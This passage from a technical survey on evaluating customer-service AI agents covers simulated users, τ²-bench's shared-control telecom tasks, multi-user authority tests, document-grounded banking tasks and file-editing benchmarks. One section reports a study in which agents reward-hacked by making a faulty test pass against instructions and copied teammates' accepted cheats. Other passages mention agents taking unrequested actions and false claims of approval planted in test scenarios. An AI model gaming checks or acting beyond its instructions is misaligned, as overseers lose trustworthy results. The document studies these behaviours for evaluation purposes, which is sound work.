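To test how stable such comparisons are, Bodhwani and colleagues ranked 25 agent configurations with a model judge and compared the ranking with the one from τ²-bench's automatic checks. The rank correlation was 0.94 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer and 0.93 with GPT-5.4. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. Most decisions about a new release involve close pairs. Because the judge and the automatic checks scored the same simulated conversations, the high correlations show that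 the ranking holds when the simulator changes, but not that real customers would produce the same ranking.

The ranking test by Zhou and colleagues used real users, and even the best simulator got 6 of 36 pairs wrong. However, the test measured reactions to the agent's work, and the sessions were very different from customer service.

The deciding experiment would give at least two versions of an agent to both people and simulated users, then compare the gains:

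error in the gain = (new − old, with simulated users) − (new − old, with people)

If this error stayed close to zero for changes to the instructions, the tools and the model, simulation would be good enough for comparing versions. The changes tested should include some that simulators are likely to misjudge, such as changes to how the agent handles terse or annoyed customers. Neither τ-bench experiment could measure this error, because its participants all dealt with the same agent. Google's ConvApparel, which *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* describes, comes closer to measuring it. It contains 4,146 conversations between people and clothes-shopping assistants, some deliberately good and some deliberately bad, so researchers can check whether a simulated user responds to the difference as people do.

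Researchers should also check whether the same conversations fail, and for the same reasons, because simulated and human conversations could have matching pass rates even if the failures involve entirely different customers. Kantharuban and Mueller pair each simulated conversation with a human one on the same task. They measure how often the two have the same outcome and, when both fail, whether the same party is at fault.

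Testing small changes with real people is expensive. At a success rate of about 64%, a team would need roughly 700 human conversations per version to estimate the difference in success rate to within five points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* aimed to collect 495 for its whole study. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed somewhat. A team can therefore use people to confirm a large gain and to look for failures that simulated users miss, but most teams can't afford enough conversations to confirm a two-point gain.

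### Results from older agents

*Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, as its agent, partly because the model was older than the benchmark and couldn't have trained on it. Its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. A stronger agent may handle terse or confusing messages that made GPT-4o fail, which would shrink the gap between success rates with real people and with simulated users.

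However, the gap persisted with GPT-5.2, the agent Kantharuban and Mueller used when they found a 21-point difference without a persona. The excessive politeness and cooperation also come from the simulating models, so a better agent will not remove them. When *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, five simulators ranked in nearly the same order on the index. That test still used human conversations with GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show how people would behave with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

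The dialect gap is the result that most needs replicating. Seshadri and colleagues measured it with one agent, and a newer agent might narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. A company can't tell which by using the simulated users tested so far, so it would have to recruit speakers of each dialect or compare outcomes among its own customers.

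## Tests in which the user or other parties can also act

When a customer contacts a phone company because their phone shows "No Service", the support agent can look up the account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode. The agent has to find out what the phone shows, explain what to press and ask whether it worked. Testing this requires shared control, where both the user and the agent can change the state of the system.

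### Two players and one phone

Sierra built τ²-bench, the second version of its benchmark, in 2025 to test agents when the user can also act. In its telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for a mock phone. Half of the customer's tools read something, such as the status bar, and half change something, such as airplane mode. In the retail and airline tasks, the customer has no tools.

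In one telecom task, a customer has no service because airplane mode is on and his SIM card is loose. He considers the problem solved only when the status bar shows a signal, so an agent can't satisfy him just by announcing success. This may be why Advani found so few false reports of success in the telecom tasks.

Sierra models the setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action moves the world from one state to another, the new state depends only on the current state and the action, and a reward scores the result. "Partially observable" means that no player sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each player chooses its own actions from what it has seen. The model has seven elements:

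| Element | In John Smith's task |
|---|---|
| State (S) | The company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the conversation. At the start, airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. |
| Actions (A) | Tool calls and messages, one player at a time. The agent can look up a customer, and Smith can toggle airplane mode. |
| Messages (M) | Anything the two write to each other, such as "Is airplane mode on?" |
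| Observations (O) | The result of a player's own tool call, or the other player's message. Smith sees that the SIM card is invalid, but the agent knows only if he mentions it. |
| Transition function (T) | The rules for what each action changes and what the player then sees. With airplane mode off, reseating the SIM card restores the signal. |
| Reward (R) | A score from 0 to 1 for both players together. Here it is 1 if the phone ends up connected. |
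| Instructions (U) | Smith's brief and the agent's policy. |

The two sets of records are linked, so an action on one side can affect the other. If the agent turns on roaming in the company's records, for example, the customer's phone can connect abroad.

In the recorded conversation for this task, Smith checked his phone and the result listed both faults. He told the agent only that airplane mode was on and that there was no signal. The agent had him switch airplane mode off. When he reported that there was still no signal, the agent asked about the SIM card and had him reseat it. When Sierra let the agent operate the phone itself, it saw both faults in one tool result.

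### Composing tasks from faults

Sierra's task writers didn't write each telecom task by hand. They wrote a collection of small faults, each with three kinds of function:

- **Set-up:** turn airplane mode on.
- **Solution:** toggle airplane mode.
- **Check:** confirm that the phone's service status is "connected".

The faults fall into 15 groups, and faults in the same group are alternatives or can't occur together. A generator picks at most one fault from each group and combines their functions into a task. It then confirms that the checks pass after all the solution steps and that the problem remains until the last step. The second confirmation rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which were a serious flaw in the original airline set.

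This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Sierra chose these so that they were balanced across three complaints (no service, no mobile data and no picture messages) and across the number of faults, from two to nine. Restoring service takes 2.3 actions on average, compared with 6.0 for picture messages.

A shop could build return tasks the same way, by combining faults such as a missing order number, an expired return period and a closed payment card. Tasks built this way test only the faults that someone wrote. Tasks that share faults also tend to succeed or fail together, so 114 of them provide less evidence than 114 unrelated tasks.

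The telecom score depends only on the final checks, so an agent that never asked who Smith was would still pass his task once the phone connected.

### Separating reasoning from guidance

An agent can fail Smith because it doesn't know how to fix the phone, or because it can't get him to do it. Sierra separated these causes by running the telecom tasks in three modes:

| Mode | Who operates the phone | What the agent receives |
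|---|---|---|
| No user | The agent | A ticket describing the problem and the criteria for success |
| Default | The simulated customer | The customer's messages |
| Oracle plan | The simulated customer | The full list of tool calls that solves the task, for both parties |

GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of default trials and o4-mini in 42%. Without a user, their success rates rose to about 52% and 67%. Both models also did better than in default mode when they were given the plan, and o4-mini gained more. Working out the solution was therefore part of the difficulty even when a customer operated the phone.

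The gap was widest on short tasks, at 30 to 40 points, and fell below 20 points as the number of actions rose. Default success was close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions, and success also fell on long tasks when the models worked solo, without a customer.

Poor explanations by the agent account for only part of the 18- and 25-point differences. The solo agent starts with a written ticket, while the default agent has to question the customer to learn what the problem is. The simulated customer can also make a mistake that ruins the trial.

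These are 2025 results, and current models score far higher. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 98.0% without prompt tuning and with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. Sierra's plain-language summary for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference still gives an out-of-date range of 34–49% for the best current assistants.

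A model that scores 99.1% in the default mode could score at most 0.9 points higher in a solo run, so the gap between the two modes has almost disappeared for the leading models on these tasks. Part of the rise in scores may come from Sierra's March 2026 repairs, which also covered the telecom tasks.

### Is guiding people still hard?

Two newer tests suggest that interaction with a user remains difficult in other settings. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 needed facts that only the simulated user had. Its success rate rose sharply when it received all of these facts at the start, and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The paper attributes most of the benchmark's difficulty to interaction. On failed tasks, the agent tended to ask too few questions or too many. The simulated user supplies facts but doesn't operate a device, so the result applies only to the part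 of phone support in which the agent asks the user for information.

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a voice agent can guide a pedestrian through a simulated city to a particular entrance. The agent has the map and the walker's approximate position, but only the walker knows which way they are facing. The route tool returns compass bearings, so the agent has to infer the walker's direction and turn "north" into "keep going straight" or "turn around". The walker may keep moving while the agent prepares its next instruction. The agent passes if the walker is at the destination when the call ends and has taken a reasonably efficient route.

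None of the five voice systems passed more than 53.3% of these navigation trials. The phone in τ²-bench waits for the next instruction, so an agent could do well there and still be too slow to guide someone who is walking. But the navigation test has only nine scenarios and adds noise and a poor telephone line, so its results can't show how much of the failure comes from guidance alone.

### A more dependable simulated customer

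Giving the customer tools also made the simulation more reliable. Two reviewers read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides, and Sierra counted the customer's mistakes:

| Domain | Conversations | Errors that made the task impossible | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
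| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The paper's caption incorrectly lists telecom as having no critical errors. The fall in total errors is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in critical errors could be due to chance because it is based on three cases.

The mock phone prevents some errors because the customer can check it instead of inventing an answer. If the agent asks about the SIM card, for example, the customer calls a tool and reports the result. The customer is also prompted to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to refuse requests for several actions at once.

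Those rules make the simulated customer less realistic. Real customers restart the phone before anyone suggests it, press the wrong switch, or say they have done something when they haven't. An agent that never verifies a step could do well with Sierra's obedient customer but badly with real callers. A team can test this by having the simulated customer skip one instruction and claim to have followed it, in which case the agent should notice that the phone's state doesn't match the claim.

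A capable simulated customer may solve the task without the agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of how to train agents, used the retail tasks because the retail user has no tools and can't finish the job alone. A team that gives the user tools can check for this problem by pairing the simulated customer with an agent that replies only "How can I help?" Tasks that still pass are of little use for measuring the real agent.

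Sierra also varied the customer's skill. One persona is an office administrator who handles ordinary phone functions easily, and another is a retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and worries that a restart will delete family photos. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as well as with the librarian or worse. Sierra notes that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between experts and novices. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) adds this gap to a shared-control test in text and speech and examines whether the agent adapts to what it infers about the user.

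### Several users with different rights

A support agent may also serve people who disagree with each other. One partner on a family phone account might ask for a cheaper plan while the other wants to keep the current one. Sierra lists family accounts as a direction for future tests.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built three tests of this kind and ran them on 26 models. In the first, people of different rank send the agent instructions together. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The agent lists which instructions it accepts and then carries them out. In the second, the agent controls access to confidential records, such as salaries, that only some users may see. Some unauthorised users claim to have permission. In the third, the agent has to find a meeting time by asking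 each participant when they are free.

The results for three of the strongest models show that a good score on one test doesn't carry over to another:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Protecting records | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

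GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a record, but it often failed to help people who had a right to the information. A test that scored only leaks would have ranked it first of the three. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a test that stops after one request would miss most of its leaks.

The first test scores the choice of instructions with F1, which penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused instructions:

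F1 = 2 × (valid instructions accepted) / (all instructions accepted + all valid instructions)

Suppose four instructions are valid and the agent accepts all four plus one that it should have refused. Its F1 score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 4), or 0.89. That score is reasonable if the fifth instruction was about the format of a report, but much too high if it was to reveal a salary. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing score instead. Its coding tasks contain 12 style instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege, and an agent gets credit only if it follows every instruction that should take precedence. All-or-nothing scoring is better for instructions to move money or reveal private data.

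Yang and colleagues fixed the order of authority in advance, and the software passed every person's message to the model as text from a single "user", with a name attached. Real authority also depends on the subject. A chief executive outranks an HR director but may have no right to read a medical file. Yang and colleagues recommend deriving authority from written rules on ownership, delegation and consent, and enforcing it outside the model.

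None of the three tests requires the agent to get consent from someone other than the requester before it acts. The meeting test comes closest, since the agent can't settle on a time until every required person is available. τ²-bench's retail policy requires a "yes" from the customer, but the customer is also the person asking for the change. A company whose agent needs a manager's approval will probably have to write its own tests.

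### Other agents

Some companies split the work among several agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sets out a fair test of whether this helps. It compares a single agent on τ²-bench with a team built from the same model, in which one agent talks to the customer, a second calls the tools and a third interprets the policy. All the team's model calls, including its internal discussion, count toward one budget of output text. Without such a limit, a team might score higher only because it used more computing.

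Agents that read one another's work can also pick up reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told the agent to stop and report a task it couldn't complete, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

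When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each teammate's last submission, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. Among agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that instruction alone, 30 of 68 single agents (44%) cheated. A later experiment isolated the effect by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the file. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

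Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the file, 59 of the 172 agents that read them still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate warned the team in its chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

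The habit carried over within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, while 32% of the other agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting a new session for each customer may therefore reduce this carryover, though Vaid did not test customer service.

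Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show how easily a cheat spreads under these conditions, but not how often one would appear in a working company.

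For a shop, the case history is the nearest equivalent of the shared file. If one agent issues a refund without the required check and the system marks the case "completed", the next agent may treat that as permission to skip the check too. A test that always starts with a clean history can't detect this.

### A refund that needs two people's consent

Suppose the shop sells a food processor with a spare bowl for $140. The machine arrives broken but the bowl, worth $20, is fine. The agent can refund up to $100 by itself, and a supervisor must approve anything larger after seeing a photo of the damage. The test has two simulated people, each with their own tools and a separate conversation with the agent:

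| Party | Entitled to | Not entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Request a refund, upload the photo, accept or decline an amount | Approve the refund |
| Supervisor | Approve or refuse a stated amount on a stated order | Accept an amount for the customer |
| Agent | Request approval, issue the refund that both have agreed to | Approve a refund over $100 or change the approved amount |

The customer asks for $140 and mentions that "a manager already okayed this", which is false. The supervisor approves $120, because the customer is keeping the bowl. The customer's brief is to accept $120 if the agent explains why. The trial passes only if all of these conditions hold:

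1. The database contains exactly one new refund, for $120 on this order, and no other unexpected change.
2. The approvals log contains an approval for that order and amount, made from the supervisor's login before the refund.
3. The customer agreed to $120 before the refund, knowing that it was the amount on offer.
4. The agent did not try to issue any refund before it had both agreements.

Rules can check the first two conditions and the part of the fourth that concerns the supervisor. A model judge or a person has to read the conversation to find when the customer agreed. The second condition relies on the login because anybody can type "approved" in a chat. In the live shop, the refund tool should also block any refund without a logged approval. The test should still count a blocked attempt as a failure, because the agent would have issued the refund if the tool had allowed it.

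Small changes to the starting conditions produce further tasks:

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor refuses | No refund, and the agent tells the customer about the refusal |
| The supervisor doesn't reply | No refund, the request stays open, and the agent says that it is waiting |
| A warehouse worker writes "approved" | No refund until the supervisor approves |
| The case history shows another agent's $130 refund without approval, marked "completed" | $120, after both agreements |

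The team should run the last version with and without the old refund in the history, several times each way. If the agent skips the approval more often when the old refund is there, it is copying the earlier mistake.

When a trial fails, the amount paid helps to locate the cause. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, sorts an agent's responses into five kinds. Four apply to this refund: the agent may choose one of the requested amounts, choose an amount nobody requested, act on more than one request, or take no action. The fifth covers responses the grader can't classify. An agent that pays $140 has followed the customer instead of the supervisor, so its instructions on authority need work. One that pays $130 has invented a compromise, and one that pays both $120 and $140 may have treated the two requests as separate cases.

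## Testing agents that work from documents

τ-bench's retail and airline agents start every conversation with the whole policy in their instructions. Many companies keep their rules in hundreds of product pages, internal procedures and old announcements, so the agent has to find the right ones before it can act.

Suppose an $80 kettle stops heating 75 days after delivery and the customer wants a refund. Three pages in the shop's knowledge base bear on the request. Under the current returns policy, customers have 30 days to return goods. A warranty page makes an exception for faulty electrical goods, which qualify for a refund for 90 days. Last year's policy, which nobody deleted, allowed 60 days for everything. The agent should refund the $80, and it can go wrong at several points:

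| Step | How to test it | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Check the search log for the required pages | The warranty page never comes up |
| Find the passage | Supply the page and ask which sentence applies | The agent reads only the first paragraph |
| Notice the exception and the outdated version | Change one fact, such as the date or the product, and check that the decision changes | The agent applies the 30-day or the 60-day limit |
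| Act | Supply the decision and check the database | The agent sends a replacement |
| All of them | Run the ordinary task and check the database | Any of the above |

The day on which the kettle fails should be chosen carefully, because it determines whether the test catches an agent that uses the wrong policy. If the kettle had failed on day 40, an agent relying on last year's policy would still have issued the correct refund and passed the state check. On day 75, an agent that follows either the 30-day or the 60-day limit wrongly refuses the refund and fails.

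### Separating search from reasoning

A failed trial of the whole task doesn't show whether the agent lacked the right pages or misused them. If "found" means that the agent retrieved every document the task requires, its success rate splits into two parts:

success = P(found) × P(success if found) + P(not found) × P(success if not found)

Suppose an agent finds the documents it needs in 60% of trials. It succeeds in 70% of those trials, and in 5% of the others by guessing or from general knowledge. Its overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 44%. Perfect search would raise this to 70%. If better reasoning instead raised the success rate in trials where the agent finds the documents from 70% to 85%, the overall rate would rise only to 53%, so the team should work on search first.

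The estimate for perfect search assumes that the agent would also succeed 70% of the time on the tasks where it now misses something, but those tasks may be harder in other ways. A more direct test is to remove the search step by putting the required documents in the agent's instructions, then run every task again. Missing pages may not explain the whole difference in success rate between the two runs, because the agent also no longer has to ignore irrelevant pages. Another run that adds back the irrelevant pages from an ordinary search would measure their effect separately.

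A run with no documents shows how much the agent can do without them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested agents on US tax returns and found that access to the tax authority's documents raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 7.3 percentage points. A model may have learned many tax rules in training because they are public, but it is less likely to have learned a company's private rules.

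### τ-Knowledge

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain to Sierra's benchmark in March. The invented bank has 698 documents on its products and internal procedures, about 195,000 tokens in all. Each of the 97 tasks requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent starts with 14 tools, and the documents describe another 51. For example, it can't cancel a debit card until it finds the document that names the tool it needs. The grader checks the final state of the bank's database, which tends to be wrong if the agent has missed a document it needed.

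In one task, the owner of a design studio wants a business checking account and a business savings account, and reveals her requirements one at a time. Three accounts of each kind meet all her requirements, so the agent has to use the bank's promotions to choose between them. The October promotions ended two days before the conversation and favour different accounts from the November ones, so an agent that doesn't check the date opens the wrong accounts.

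Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked that each one was solvable with its list of required documents and that the list contained nothing unnecessary. Shi and colleagues then ran the models with and without those documents:

| Model | No documents | Own search, using a command line | Required documents supplied | Share of required text found by own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 1.0% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 46% |
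| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | 24.7% | 39.7% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 20.6% | 36.3% | 62% |

Supplying the documents eliminated about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's. Most failures remained, so these models struggled more with working out what the rules required and doing it than with finding the documents. GPT-5.2 passed only 11.9% of tasks when all 698 documents were in its instructions, which was worse than when it searched for them.

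On average, Claude Opus 4.5 found more of the required text than GPT-5.2, but it passed no more tasks. Such averages can mislead. An agent that finds all the documents for half the tasks and almost none for the rest has a better chance of passing than one that finds 60% for every task and so never has a complete set, even though the first agent's average is lower. Teams should therefore also report the share of tasks for which the agent found every required document.

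Shi and colleagues used language models to explain and group the failures. About 23% involved inefficient search or unwarranted assumptions, such as assuming that a customer who asked about referral bonuses meant credit cards. Another 14.5% involved products whose terms affect one another, and about 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. For example, one customer asks the agent to close a savings account and then open a business account, but the bank refuses business accounts to anyone with a closed account. The agent has to notice this rule in a separate document and open the business account first.

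The search method affected speed more than success. Averaged across the models, agents passed 19.2% of tasks with a command line and about 17% with either keyword search or embeddings, which match texts by meaning. With the command line, Claude Opus 4.5 took three minutes per task and GPT-5.2 took 26, longer than most customers would wait.

#### Scores since March

Sierra's later post, *𝜏-knowledge*, reports that GPT-5.5 leads with 37.4%. GPT-5.5 passed 20.6% of tasks in all four attempts, up from 9.3% for the leader in March. It made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2, with more precise queries, and searched again when the conversation changed direction. Weaker models often searched once at the start. Some also took the right actions but then added others the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

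By the start of December 2026, the best score had doubled. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one task is worth. All three are higher than the best score in March, even when models were given the required documents, so better search probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Sierra has also corrected how the banking tasks are graded, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

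Weak search can also hide improvements in other parts of an agent. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested an agent on the banking tasks with three files of written guidance, covering conversation, banking procedures and search. The guidance helped when the agent had the right documents, but noisy search sharply lowered every agent's scores. A team that changes its agent's instructions should therefore test the change both with the right documents supplied and with ordinary search.

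### Old versions and conflicting sources

Real document collections contain superseded policies and staff messages that misstate the rules. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test for this that a company could copy. It covers 60 topics, such as parental leave and expense limits, with four dated versions of each rule. For 18 topics, the collection also includes a chat message, only a few days old, with a wrong value. The test asks for the current rule, so a search that simply prefers the newest text will fail. In the shop, the wrong message could be a colleague's note that "faulty kettles get 45 days now".

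Agents must not be able to spot the false documents without reading them. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business rules that change from one stage to the next, mixes drafts, expired rates and outdated chat messages with the valid documents. To remove superficial clues, it matches the length, formatting and file names of documents with and without rules, and resets the files' modification dates.

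Some test questions should have no answer in the documents. If the shop has no rule on kettles bought as gifts, the agent should say so and ask a colleague. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when a company's chats, emails, reports and slides don't contain enough evidence, and whether they can resolve conflicts between these sources.

### Checking written answers

When an agent answers a question without changing any records, there is no final state to check. For research agents, Anthropic suggests checking whether the sources support the claims, whether the answer includes the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative rather than just the first ones the agent found. These checks also suit a support agent that answers from documents.

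The first two can be scored as shares:

support = supported claims / all claims in the answer

coverage = required facts stated / all required facts

Suppose a customer asks how to get a refund for a faulty kettle. An expert lists three facts the answer must include: the 90-day limit, the free return label, and the need to send back the base as well as the jug. The agent mentions the 90-day limit and the free label, but adds that the money will arrive within two days, when the documents allow up to ten. The documents support two of the agent's three claims, and the answer covers two of the three required facts, so the agent scores 67% for both support and coverage.

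To measure support, a model judge splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the passage the agent relied on. Like any model judge, it needs to be calibrated against human judgments. The team can't rely on the support score alone, because an agent can reach full support by saying almost nothing. For example, the answer "Faulty goods may qualify for a refund" is true but leaves out what the customer needs to know.

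Both scores can miss an answer based on an outdated page. For example, last year's policy may fully support the answer "You have 60 days" even if the limit has since changed. A rule can check each source against a list of current, approved documents. If a question has a single right answer, such as the number of days, a program can check the answer itself.

*Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026), a study of a security agent in a live company system, scores retrieval, faithfulness to the sources and correctness separately. Comparing the scores helps diagnose problems. An answer that is faithful but wrong probably came from the wrong document. If an answer is correct but unfaithful, the agent may have relied on what the model learned in training, and it could answer incorrectly once the company changes the relevant rule.

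The penalty for an unsupported claim should depend on the claim's consequences. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey's legal test in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every other criterion. That is reasonable for an invented court case but would be too harsh for a wrong delivery estimate.

### Agents that produce or edit files

Two good spreadsheets for the same request can have different layouts, so comparing an agent's file with a reference file would fail a lot of good work. Graders instead check properties that any acceptable file should have.

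Some of these properties are easy for a program to check. Microsoft's *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses 200 practical tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint from a Chinese computer-skills exam, with 7,118 machine-checkable criteria. The best agent earned 68.8% of the points, compared with 95.5% for reference solutions. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) also checks that the file opens and can be edited, and deducts points for unintended changes that the user would have to repair. Experts score the same files as the checking code, and the team revises the code wherever the scores differ.

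#### Would a banker send it?

Professional work also needs expert judgement. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to create *BankerToolBench*, a set of 100 tasks of the kind junior bankers do, such as building a financial model or preparing client slides. Bankers took an average of five hours per task. The agents received source files, market data and company filings, and had to deliver finished files.

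Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and weighted each criterion from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). The score is the weighted share of criteria that the files meet. A grading agent opens the files and checks every criterion. Its verdicts matched the human bankers' verdicts 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with one another.

GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half the criteria. Bankers also rated how close the models' files were to something they would send to their boss, and judged none ready to send as is. Lau and colleagues then set a pass mark corresponding to the bankers' rating of "needs light edits" or better. GPT-5.4 reached that mark on 16% of tasks and met all the critical criteria on only 2%.

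A weighted average can hide a fatal mistake. If a task's criteria have a total weight of 600, failing one critical criterion lowers the score by less than two points. In one file, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue. In another, the same revenue figure was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. A team should therefore report critical failures separately from the score.

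Although the bankers rated 0% of the files ready for clients, more than half would use them as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client delivery*. The models they reviewed are no longer the best available. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.47% in November on the analyst research tasks in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, but that is a different test and can't show whether the model would satisfy the bankers. Epoch AI's hand grading suggests that newer models still fall short of a professional standard on some office work.

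The result would be easier to interpret alongside ratings of human work, since senior bankers may seldom send a junior colleague's first draft unchanged. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) makes that comparison for a simpler document, the plan for storing and sharing data that accompanies a US medical research proposal. Twenty-one experts rated human-written, GPT and Llama versions of ten plans. They rated the GPT versions significantly higher than the human ones, and only three experts recognised the GPT versions as machine-written. Only nine of the 21 were satisfied with the human version, so rating the models alone against an ideal plan would have been misleading.

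Model judges can also be too lenient with documents. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a model judge gave documents much higher scores than trained raters did, though the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

#### Edits that should cancel out

A different risk in editing is that the agent makes the requested change but damages something else. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this damage without a reference file by giving a model an edit and then, in a fresh session, its reverse. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back together in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference from it counts as damage.

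They ran ten such pairs in a row on real documents from 52 fields. For each field, they wrote a program that compares content and ignores form. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. General-purpose measures, including a model judge, were poor substitutes for these programs.

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average:

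| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The loss averaged just over 1% per edit, but it came mostly from occasional severe errors, which a reviewer who checks only a few edits could miss. Short tests also poorly predicted the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64%. Giving four of the models tools for reading, writing and running code made the results slightly worse, though Laban and colleagues used only a basic agent, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

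A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues also checked that the models had attempted the edits. A company that uses the method needs the same check. It also needs to test some one-way edits, because the second step can reverse a mistake made in the first and hide it.

### Access rights and changing documents

Most of these tests give the agent one fixed collection of documents and permission to read all of it. In τ-Knowledge, the instructions forbid the agent from revealing internal bank procedures to customers, but the state check can't detect whether it does. A company can test access rights by having two people with different permissions ask the same question. The grader should check the search log as well as the reply, because an agent that retrieves a restricted page may reveal its contents later in the conversation.

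Documents can also change while the agent is working. *Context2Agent Bench* changes its rules only between stages, and Lau and colleagues say their test doesn't cover changing guidance. To test this in the shop, the team could shorten the warranty from 90 days to 60 after the agent has read the page but before it issues the refund. Someone first has to decide which version applies. If the shop honours the terms in force on the day of purchase, the customer should still get the $80, and an agent that rereads the page and refuses has made a mistake.

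Documents may even contain text written to manipulate the agent, which calls for hostile tests.

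## Testing agents that speak and listen

A customer who phones the shop about a cracked kettle may reach an agent with the same tools and returns policy as the one that answers typed messages, but a voice agent can fail in more ways. It can mishear an order number, especially if the line is poor, the street is noisy or the caller has an unfamiliar accent. It can stay silent for so long that the customer thinks the call has dropped. It also has to judge when to speak, stopping if the customer interrupts with "no, the other card" but carrying on if the customer says "mm-hmm", coughs or tells a child to wait.

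Some voice agents are cascades, in which one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Others use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound directly. Most of the tests below are full duplex, meaning both sides can talk and listen at the same time.

### One wrong letter

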